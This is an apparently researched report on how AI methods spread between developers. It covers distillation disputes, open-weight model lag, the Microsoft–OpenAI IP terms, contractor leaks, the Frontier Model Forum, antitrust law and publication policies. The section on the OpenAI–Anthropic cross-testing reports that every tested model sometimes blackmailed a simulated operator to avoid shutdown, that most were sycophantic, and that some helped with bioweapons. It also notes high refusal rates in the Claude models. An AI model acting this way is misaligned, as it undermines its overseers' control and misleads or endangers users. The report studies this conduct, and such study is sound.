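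The dispute reached governments after Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the American government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop K3 (The Express Tribune, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce replied that there was no evidence for such claims, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also pointed to the very short interval between American and Chinese releases.

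By the dates in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Kimi K3 appeared only about five weeks after Fable 5, which limits what distillation could have contributed. Moonshot could not have pretrained a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on Fable 5's answers in that time, but it could have used them in the last stage of post-training. Developers can react quickly to a new release. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours.

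In September American security agencies accused several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models "at an industrial scale" since at least 2024, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made its own allegation against Moonshot later that month. By late November OpenAI and Anthropic had blocked Moonshot, and it had reportedly started distilling Google and Meta models instead, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

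Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) suggests that distillation could undercut American limits on chip exports, since Chinese companies can build on abilities that American companies paid for. Anthropic, which supports the limits, argues that distillation makes them more important, because collecting and training on so much text takes advanced chips. Both could be right if distillation reduces the compute a company needs without eliminating it.

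### How far behind open models are

Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. He measured the gap from the date a closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index that combines many tests. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Seven weeks earlier, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* presented Epoch AI's estimate for cybersecurity. The best open model in that field was GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai). Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 160 points, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

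Some of the difference between three months and six to seven months comes from the choice of model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, too late for Epoch AI's estimate. Including the model might not have changed the result much, because, as Maier describes, Moonshot deliberately reduced its ability to write working attacks on software before releasing the weights.

The measured lag also depends on when it is measured, and will nearly always be shorter on the day of a release than just before the next one. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December, only because 29 days had passed. GLM-5.3 had been out for at least four weeks when Epoch AI published its estimate, so its lag at release was closer to five or six months.

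It is less clear that open models are especially weak in cybersecurity. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two months after GPT-5.2, so it lagged less there than it did overall. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model for its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found that leading open models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

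The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a statistical comparison posted on LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are private. This supports what one of Shlegeris's readers suspected, that test scores overstate how capable open models are.

General estimates of how far open models lag have changed little over the past year. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months for the first part of 2026. All these figures compare publicly available models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private ones. The lag behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's unreleased models is longer, but outsiders cannot measure by how much.

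### Why shared methods need not close a compute gap

Epoch AI argues that open developers probably won't catch up completely while they have much less compute, even if they can read the same papers, study each other's weights and distil closed models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A new method narrows the gap only if it raises efficiency more for the company with less compute. If it doubles efficiency for both, a company with ten units of compute gets the equivalent of twenty and a company with one unit gets the equivalent of two, so the ratio is still ten to one.

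Smaller developers are unlikely to catch up with richer ones by inventing new methods. Scarcity does push them towards efficient methods, such as DeepSeek's GRPO, but testing ideas at scale takes compute. Richer companies can also pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Copying methods helps more but takes time. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, and several developers released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But a company that understood a competitor's method on the day of release might still need three months to train a model with it. Richer companies can also copy smaller ones, which is especially easy when the smaller ones publish.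 MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research.

Distillation is the only route that clearly favours companies that are behind, because a leader has no better public model to learn from. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage several-fold but does not eliminate it, and describes the evidence as patchy.

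A rough calculation supports this guess. In the formula by Ho and colleagues, capability depends on the logarithm of compute, so ten times as much compute is worth 0.168 × ln(10), or about 0.39 units of capability. The frontier in their data was rising by 0.55 units a year, so a developer with a tenth of the compute and equally good methods should be about eight months behind. A three-month lag corresponds to only a 2.3-fold compute disadvantage, and a six-month lag to about a 5-fold one. Something is therefore making up for part of the missing compute, and distillation is a likely candidate. If the frontier now moves faster than in those data, however, the same compute disadvantage produces a shorter lag, and distillation would explain less.

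Moonshot's expectations suggest that compute remains its main constraint. The company usually leaves six months between major releases, and *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that the company expects this gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing.

### Why companies release weights or keep them

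Giving away a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars makes most sense for a company that earns its money elsewhere or needs to attract users quickly. In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg argued that open release would make AI safer through outside scrutiny and let the community improve Meta's models. Meta earns most of its income from advertising, so it had less AI revenue to lose. Open weights also help Chinese developers reach the many foreign customers who hesitate to send their data to servers in China, because those customers can run the models on their own machines.

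Companies also release weights in response to competitors. Baidu had kept its models closed, but it released the weights of ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success with R1 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Once a good free model exists, a company with a slightly worse one can't charge much for access, so it loses less by giving the weights away.

A company with one of the best models has much more to lose by releasing it openly. Nathan Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, points out that many customers will pay extra for the most capable system, while open models tend to win on price once they can do a given task. Anyone may be able to host an open model and sell access to it in competition with its developer, who also sees less of how people use it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will gain an advantage by training their models directly on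 users' feedback.

Safety is another reason to keep weights private, because a developer cannot withdraw released weights after someone finds a dangerous use. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, so that they could repair software before attackers had a similar tool. About five months later, anyone could download Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, which had comparable abilities.

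Companies change their policies on open release as their position changes. Meta was reported to be planning a closed successor to its open Llama models, then said it would eventually offer open versions. Alibaba has also moved towards closed releases. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for eleven days before it published the weights, and was the only supplier during that time.

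## What partners, suppliers and rivals are told by agreement

Anyone can study open weights, but much research knowledge is available only if its owner agrees to share it. Frontier developers make such agreements with investors, cloud companies, data suppliers, universities and, for a narrow range of safety information, each other. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft is unusually broad because it has covered the confidential methods OpenAI uses to build its models.

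### Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's research

Microsoft has invested in OpenAI since 2019 and received rights to its intellectual property (IP) in return. From the start, the companies tied these rights to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That definition is too vague for a contract worth billions, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) recounts a 2024 press report that the companies had privately agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft feared OpenAI would declare it too early.

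The companies signed a new agreement in October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published its main terms. Under the agreement, an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration of AGI, and rights to research end earlier than rights to finished models.

| What Microsoft may use | What it includes | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Research IP | Confidential methods for developing models and systems; models meant only for internal use or research | 2030, or earlier if the panel verifies AGI |
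| Models and products | Architecture, weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning models | 2032, including models made after AGI |
| Data-centre IP | Hardware and software | No date published |

Taken literally, these terms treat the weights of a model used only internally as research, and the weights of a model on sale as part of a product. Microsoft therefore has a claim to models that no other outsider can use, for as long as its research rights last.

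Suppose nobody has verified AGI by the end of 2030. In 2031 Microsoft could still run a new OpenAI model, examine its architecture and fine-tune it, but OpenAI would no longer have to explain how it trained the model. Microsoft would be in much the same position as a company that downloads an open-weight model without a technical report.

The October agreement also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's IP to do so before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds "significantly larger" than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. The companies gave no figure. If the thresholds work as a ceiling, they restrain Microsoft less as methods improve. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Microsoft might be able to build a leading model without coming near the limit.

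Less is public about the terms since then. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft jointly stated that their own terms had not changed (OpenAI, 2026). They changed those terms two months later. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI can license the same technology to others (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement of the new terms contains nothing about research IP.

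A finding of AGI might still end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's research methods. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead because OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but that wording covers only the payments. The missing mention of research is weak evidence that Microsoft's access to methods has ended, because the companies' February statement also referred only to models and products when, by their own account, the October research rights still applied. The company's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, lists models and infrastructure among the OpenAI property Microsoft can use in its products, but doesn't mention methods. The research rights have probably survived, but only the full contract could confirm it.

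A right to know OpenAI's methods is also of little use unless its researchers take the time to explain them. In October 2024 the New York Times reported that the head of Microsoft's AI division had complained heatedly to an OpenAI employee that OpenAI was delivering new technology too slowly. OpenAI staff, for their part, complained that Microsoft's engineers had downloaded important software without following the agreed procedure.

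Microsoft's rights can also deter companies that OpenAI wants to buy. OpenAI's planned $3 billion purchase of Windsurf, which makes a coding tool, collapsed in July 2025. Bloomberg reported that Windsurf had not wanted Microsoft to get its technology and that OpenAI had failed to persuade Microsoft to make an exception.

Microsoft or OpenAI could sue the other over a breach, but both would have a lot to lose. In October 2025 Microsoft's stake in OpenAI was worth about $135 billion, and OpenAI had committed to buying another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft later seemed ready to dispute OpenAI's deal with Amazon but did not go to court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

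### What Amazon gets from OpenAI

Amazon's deal with OpenAI includes no right to research methods, as far as the companies have announced. Amazon planned to invest $50 billion, and OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of computing on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip. The deal also made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of agents. Since the April 2026 change to Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, OpenAI has also been free to sell all its products through any cloud, including Amazon's, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*.

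Even so, a chip supplier learns something from helping a customer. The customer's engineers have to describe part of a training run to report that it stalls because the chips exchange data too slowly. Anthropic announced in 2024 that its engineers were writing low-level code for Amazon's Trainium chip and helping Amazon's designers with later versions. Amazon is also an investor in Anthropic. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, reported in January 2025 that Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's AI partnerships can give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lack.

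### Data contractors that serve several rivals

Developers also reveal some of their plans when they order training data. For instance, a company might ask a contractor for 5,000 spreadsheet problems written by accountants, each with a marking scheme that deducts points for unexplained assumptions. The contractor now knows that the company considers its model weak at spreadsheets, how it intends to reward better answers, and roughly when it needs the data. A contractor with three competing clients can compare their orders. Its contracts forbid it to disclose the orders, but an employee who has spent months refining one client's marking scheme will probably write a better one for the next client.

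Companies sometimes protect their clients' information carelessly. In June 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI, then one of the largest data contractors, kept instructions for clients' projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open. Some, which Google had marked confidential, described weaknesses in its chatbot Bard and how contractors should help correct them. That month Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for about $14 billion. Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave because a competitor would own almost half of a company that knew Google's plans.

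The best-documented theft from a contractor happened at Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), a group called TeamPCP broke into a widely used security scanner and obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, free software that connects applications to AI models. In late March 2026 the group used those credentials to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed them. The maintainers removed both versions in about 40 minutes, but Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

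A second group, Lapsus$, then claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data. According to court filings and the hackers, this included 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of recorded interviews and identity documents. Meta paused its work with Mercor while it investigated. OpenAI also investigated but kept its projects going.

Mercor confirmed the breach, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the hackers obtained its clients' methods. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Wired, says the theft may have exposed how several developers select and label data. Nolan calls such reports unconfirmed. The size of the stolen data is a poor guide to how much, if anything, it reveals about those methods, because interviews and identity documents make up nearly three quarters of it, while a marking scheme that took months to get right might fill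 a few pages.

Information can also leak into a developer through its contractor. In a lawsuit described by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the plaintiffs allege that Mercor trained clients' models on materials that other companies may own. They also allege that it monitored contractors' computers and shared the data with clients. Mercor disputes the claims. If an accountant bases a training task on her employer's spreadsheets, the developer may acquire her employer's secrets without knowing it.

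Developers can sue a contractor or stop paying it, but neither makes a method secret again once a rival has read it. They can limit the damage in advance by splitting a project among several suppliers so that none sees all of it. However, this makes it harder to keep the data consistent, and each additional supplier could also leak.

### Universities and the right to publish

Universities seldom accept the secrecy that developers expect of data contractors, because students and professors need to publish. At the University of California, Berkeley, companies can pay to join the BAIR Open Research Commons, where their researchers work on projects with the university's AI researchers. Participants publish the results and open-source the code. A company gets no exclusive rights to the work, but it helps choose the research questions, learns the results before the paper appears and gets to know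 students it may want to hire.

Other research contracts can give a sponsor slightly more control. Stanford lets a company delay a paper by up to 90 days to comment or apply for a patent, but the university will not accept a project if it expects the sponsor to try to suppress the results. American export rules also discourage universities from letting a sponsor block publication, because research that they are free to publish is largely exempt from export controls, and they could lose that exemption.

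Even 90 days can be valuable in AI. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, or by about a third in 90 days. A sponsor that starts using a method while the paper is under review therefore gains a temporary advantage.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to share certain safety information. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the sharing is voluntary, and the companies' experts and lawyers had spent the past year helping to define its scope. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists three categories of information.

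| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards; deliberately corrupted training data |
| Threats of unauthorised access or manipulation | Likely attackers, methods of attack, technical signs of an intrusion |
| Capabilities of concern | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; models acting autonomously |

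Companies benefit from sharing jailbreaks because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on other models. A member that learns of a jailbreak early can strengthen its own safeguards before attackers try the prompt on its models.

None of the categories covers how to build a better model, though the last comes close. A company that warns competitors about what its unreleased model can do in a cyberattack also tells them that the capability is achievable. A competitor may then put compute into research it had considered too uncertain.

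Sharing of this kind also has a free-rider problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of six members finds ten flaws a year in its own models, all different, and that half of each member's flaws also affect everyone else's. If all six share, each knows of 35 flaws in its own models: the ten it found and five from each of the others. If one member withholds its findings, it still knows of 35, while the others know of only 30. It also avoids admitting its weaknesses to competitors. Sharing therefore relies on members expecting that a company that never contributes will eventually stop receiving.

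The members have not published the agreement, so it is unclear whether it contains anything stronger. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Frontier Model Forum described the system as established, but outsiders still cannot check what a member has to report, if anything, or whether it faces a penalty for not reporting. The agreement also does not replace incident reporting, in which a company notifies a regulator within a set time after something has gone wrong. The Forum itself distinguishes this from its own sharing.

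Developers outside the Forum, which in 2025 included xAI and all the Chinese companies, do not take part. News of a flaw that affects every large model might therefore reach the six members quickly and other developers only when it became public. The members also share interests beyond safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists a brief on "adversarial distillation" from February 2026, the same month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of it.

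### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In early summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The companies gave each other access through the interface developers normally use, and relaxed some external safeguards so they would not interrupt the tests. They exchanged results privately, then published their reports in August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

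Anthropic concentrated on harmful behaviour in simulated situations, such as a model discovering that its operator planned to replace it. In most respects, OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing than Claude or o3 to help a simulated user cause serious harm, including by developing biological weapons. Every model tested sometimes tried to blackmail its simulated operator to avoid being shut down. Every model except o3 was also sycophantic to some degree, agreeing too readily with the user.

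OpenAI's tests found that Claude was good at following its developer's instructions when they conflicted with a user's, but that some jailbreaks worked better on it than on o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined much less often and gave more wrong answers.

Each company had designed its tests while working on its own models, so the results are a poor basis for ranking the two. A prompt format that suits one company's models may work poorly with the other's, and a developer has usually trained away the failures that its own tests detect. That is why a rival's tests may reveal problems that a company did not think to look for, which is the best argument for the exercise. The companies exchanged findings about finished models and some of their testing methods, but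 neither needed to see the other's weights, data or training recipe.

Commercial rivalry interfered almost immediately. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms of service, but promised to keep access open for safety evaluations and benchmarking. Companies can also test each other's models without an agreement once the models are on sale. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, free software that automates much of this testing, along with results for 14 models from several developers. An agreement is most useful when a company wants to test a model before its release, read reasoning that customers cannot see, or work with safeguards turned off.

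### Why competition law may deter cooperation

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. Executives who fix prices can go to prison, and customers who win a lawsuit can recover three times their losses. Exchanging information can be unlawful even if the companies never agree on what to do with it. Felstead argues that the possibility of a case may discourage AI companies from cooperating on safety, even where their fears are legally unfounded. In 2024 Anthropic asked the American government for guidance on what is allowed. Late that year the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which had been in force since 2000, so companies now have less guidance.

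Release plans illustrate the difficulty. Suppose two companies each intend to release a model in March, partly because each fears the other will release first. If they learn that neither is ready, both may wait until June. The delay would give each company three more months for safety testing, but customers would get a better product three months later, and the companies would face less pressure to improve it. A competition authority could see this as a tacit agreement to restrict output, whatever the companies' motives.

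An explicit agreement to pause training would be riskier still. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that an industry could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies could try to distinguish a temporary pause tied to a specific test result from that ban, but their argument would be uncomfortably similar.

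Felstead lists several forms of safety cooperation that competitors might attempt. Some are much easier to defend than others.

| What rivals exchange or agree | Main legal concern | How they could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or planned discounts | Price fixing | Safety work gives no reason to share them |
| Release dates, training schedules | Each company can slow down without fear of losing customers | Tell a regulator or neutral body instead |
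| A joint pause | Restricting output | Obtain a specific law or government approval |
| Shared compute for safety research | Reveals each company's capacity and plans | Use a separate project with its own staff and budget |
| Jailbreaks and cyber threats | Companies may add commercial details or agree to shut out a customer | Share only technical facts and let each decide alone how to respond |
| Safety tests of models already on sale | Little, since the tests do not limit what anyone sells | Publish the methods and results |

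Safety is also a reason not to share everything about progress. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race between AI teams in which each team can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Felstead cites their finding that hostility between teams increases the risk of disaster, but in the model the risk also rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that knows a competitor is close behind has more reason to skip precautions. The model is very simple, but it supports sharing information about flaws while being more careful with information about who is ahead.

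Felstead proposes clearer guidance from regulators and new laws modelled on existing ones for information sharing and joint research. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is an obvious model for joint research. It requires courts to weigh a joint project's benefits against its harms, and companies that notify the government in advance pay only the actual losses, rather than three times that amount, if they are sued and lose. The protection does not cover exchanges about prices, costs or sales unless the project reasonably requires them. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is a closer model for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities. It exempted companies from competition law when they exchanged information to prevent cyberattacks.

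Companies can already describe a joint plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department intends to challenge it. A favourable reply reduces the legal risk, but customers and smaller competitors can still sue. In the European Union, rivals can get automatic protection for some joint research if their combined market share is no more than 25%, a limit the leading AI companies could easily exceed together. They would then have to show that the benefits of their project outweighed the harm to competition.

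Under a broad exemption, the largest developers could agree on safety standards that only they can afford to meet, or use safety meetings to discuss release plans. A narrow exemption for vulnerabilities, threats and test results would cover most of what the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed to share, but would not protect an agreement to pause. Companies that want to pause together would be much safer legally if a government ordered the pause or Congress authorised it.

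## How a company decides what to publish

A company decides alone what research to publish, and everyone gets it at the same time, whereas a company sharing research with a partner negotiates what each side will learn. Researchers usually want to publish because papers build their reputations, while managers worry about competitors, customers and lawsuits. Large AI companies settle such conflicts through internal review, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from former employees and the press.

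### From a finished experiment to a public paper

Suppose a team finds a change to the training data that makes its company's models better at arithmetic. Colleagues can use the change as soon as it passes internal tests. A paper takes weeks longer, because outside reviewers expect comparisons with other methods, full experimental settings and often code that others can run. The researchers therefore have to persuade their manager that a paper is worth the time, and many results go unpublished even though nobody has forbidden publication.

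If the manager agrees, senior researchers read the draft for mistakes and for details that would help a competitor. Lawyers look for patentable inventions, private data and sentences that a plaintiff could quote in court. Communications staff consider how journalists and politicians will react. The number and order of these checks differ between companies. The company then releases the paper, asks for changes, delays it or refuses permission, though reviewers can often resolve a problem without refusing.

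| What the draft contains | Why reviewers may object | What the company can do instead of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Results from private data | They reveal what data the company has | Repeat the experiment on public data |
| A patentable invention | In many countries, publishing first forfeits the patent | Apply for the patent, then publish |
| A method planned for the next model | Competitors could adopt it | Delay the paper or leave out key settings |
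| A weakness in the company's own model | Bad press, lawsuits | Publish once there is a fix |
| A flaw in a competitor's model | Attackers could use it, and the paper may look hostile | Give the competitor time to repair it |

The software firm ServiceNow uses the first two remedies, according to Hemmadi. You.com has applied for a patent on using language models in search, although its chief executive, Richard Socher, half thinks patents are "kind of silly". He values them mainly for preventing lawsuits and earning licence fees. Cohere released its multilingual model Aya with the training data, but it keeps some performance improvements and the data behind its commercial models private.

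### Google DeepMind's stricter vetting

Google DeepMind made its name with published research such as AlphaFold. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had made publishing harder. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to the summary of the report in *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), some papers now had to wait six months, and authors needed several approvals. The wait applied to generative AI papers that the company considered strategically sensitive.

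Delaying a paper by six months can protect a company nearly as well as refusing to publish it. Suppose a competitor needs three months to test a published method and build it into a model. DeepMind would have the method to itself for three months if it published at once, and for nine months under the embargo. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, efficiency improves almost fourfold in nine months, so other advances may have overtaken the method by then. The researchers still get their paper, unless someone else publishes the same idea first.

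DeepMind also held back papers for reasons other than protecting its methods. Researchers said it withheld work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation. A person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the company does not block papers on security flaws and publishes them after giving the affected developer a chance to fix the flaws.

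Nolan (2026) recalls in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. The reply does not contradict the report, since a company can publish hundreds of papers and still delay the few that competitors most want to read.

DeepMind was already publishing less before the report appeared. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues found that it published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. They think deliberate restriction may be part of the reason. DeepMind was also turning from a research laboratory into the developer of Google's Gemini models, which would have left its staff less time to write papers even if its publication rules had not changed.

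The stricter rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to keep researchers. The data company Zeki tracked 20,900 research and engineering staff at ten companies for Nolan's article. DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. DeepMind staff also blamed low morale and competitors' offers of cash and shares. Of those who left in the past year, 60% went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, which also restrict publication, so most people probably didn't leave mainly for the freedom to publish.

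Demis Hassabis, who led DeepMind when it tightened its publication rules, gave up day-to-day control in August 2026. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, can keep or relax those rules.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta say they will publish

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. OpenAI has become more secretive about its models, beginning with GPT-4. Whether it has put more weight on sharing safety, policy and standards research is harder to judge. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, helped write several versions of its publication rules. He considered some limits reasonable for a company, but left in October 2024 partly because they had "become too much" for him. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing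 Next*, he explains that people reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he struggled to publish on all the topics he thought important.

Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it shares safety research that other developers can use, and generally withholds capabilities research so as not to speed up AI progress. Withholding capabilities research also protects its lead over competitors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the secrecy comes from principle. An Anthropic researcher said in 2025 that staff were "generally very free to publish" safety work but weighed its usefulness against the effort of writing it up. The company makes exceptions to its policy on capabilities. In December 2026, for example, it released its record of pretraining loss, but not the methods that reduced the loss.

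Meta has become stricter about publishing papers but still releases some of its models' weights. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that Meta had added another review before its Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) could publish. Meta wanted FAIR to do more for its products and spend less time on outside publication, which can help competitors. Yann LeCun, who co-founded the laboratory, told colleagues that perhaps he should resign as its chief scientist, and he announced his departure from Meta that November. heise's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson's reply: "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts may be accurate, because an extra review can discourage publication without preventing it.

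In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model small enough to run on a personal computer. In an accompanying essay, Mark Zuckerberg argued that advanced AI should be widely distributed and not controlled by a few institutions. He also defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). This principle suits Meta, which has struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and has more to learn from them than they do from it.

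Meta decides model by model whether to open its work. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In October it published the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, as Riley reports in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (2026). In late November Meta described open science as critical to medical research and said it was giving more academics funding and access to its models. Medical research gives competitors little help in building a better language model, so Meta loses less by being open there.

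### How much AI start-ups publish

More than half of the most valuable AI start-ups have never led a scientific paper, according to a study that John Ioannidis of Stanford University and his colleagues posted on the preprint site bioRxiv in July 2026. Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations* reproduces Celina Zhao's account of the study for *Science*. The researchers identified 317 "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, that existed between 1998 and 2025. They counted publications whose first or last author worked at one of these companies, because the main contributor is usually listed first and the head of the team last.

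The study found 2,077 publications, of which 1,389 were peer-reviewed and 688 were preprints. In 2025 the companies together produced only about one in every 1,000 AI papers. The most cited 5% of companies, about 16 of them, received more than 90% of the citations. OpenAI alone had nearly 40%, followed by Megvii, a Chinese computer vision company, and Hugging Face, which hosts open models. OpenAI employed roughly 4,500 people, but only eight of them had written five or more of these publications.

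The study is a poor guide to frontier developers as a group because it leaves out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups. Strauss and colleagues counted 969 generative AI papers from Google and DeepMind between January 2020 and March 2025, compared with 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. Many of the 317 companies may also sell applications built on other companies' models and have little research to report. OpenAI's share of citations probably also reflects its more open years, since papers from that period have had more time to be cited.

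Ioannidis and his colleagues also did not track blog posts or code. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, describes a "blogification" of research, in which companies announce results on their own websites because peer review can take months or years. Muon, for example, first appeared in a blog post and a public code repository. Ghosh thinks where companies publish matters less than whether outsiders get enough code, data or weights to check the work and build on it.

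Companies also have little financial reason to publish. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas contrasts them with drug companies, which can publish a discovery and still protect it with a patent. Google patented parts of the Transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta doubts that anyone pays Google to use it. Chinese companies in the study consistently published more papers than American ones.

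### What companies study and what they leave to universities

Strauss and colleagues compared the topics of corporate and academic research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An OpenAI model helped identify 1,178 of the papers as work on safety and reliability. To avoid counting joint papers more than once, they divided each one among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company was credited with half the paper and half its citations.

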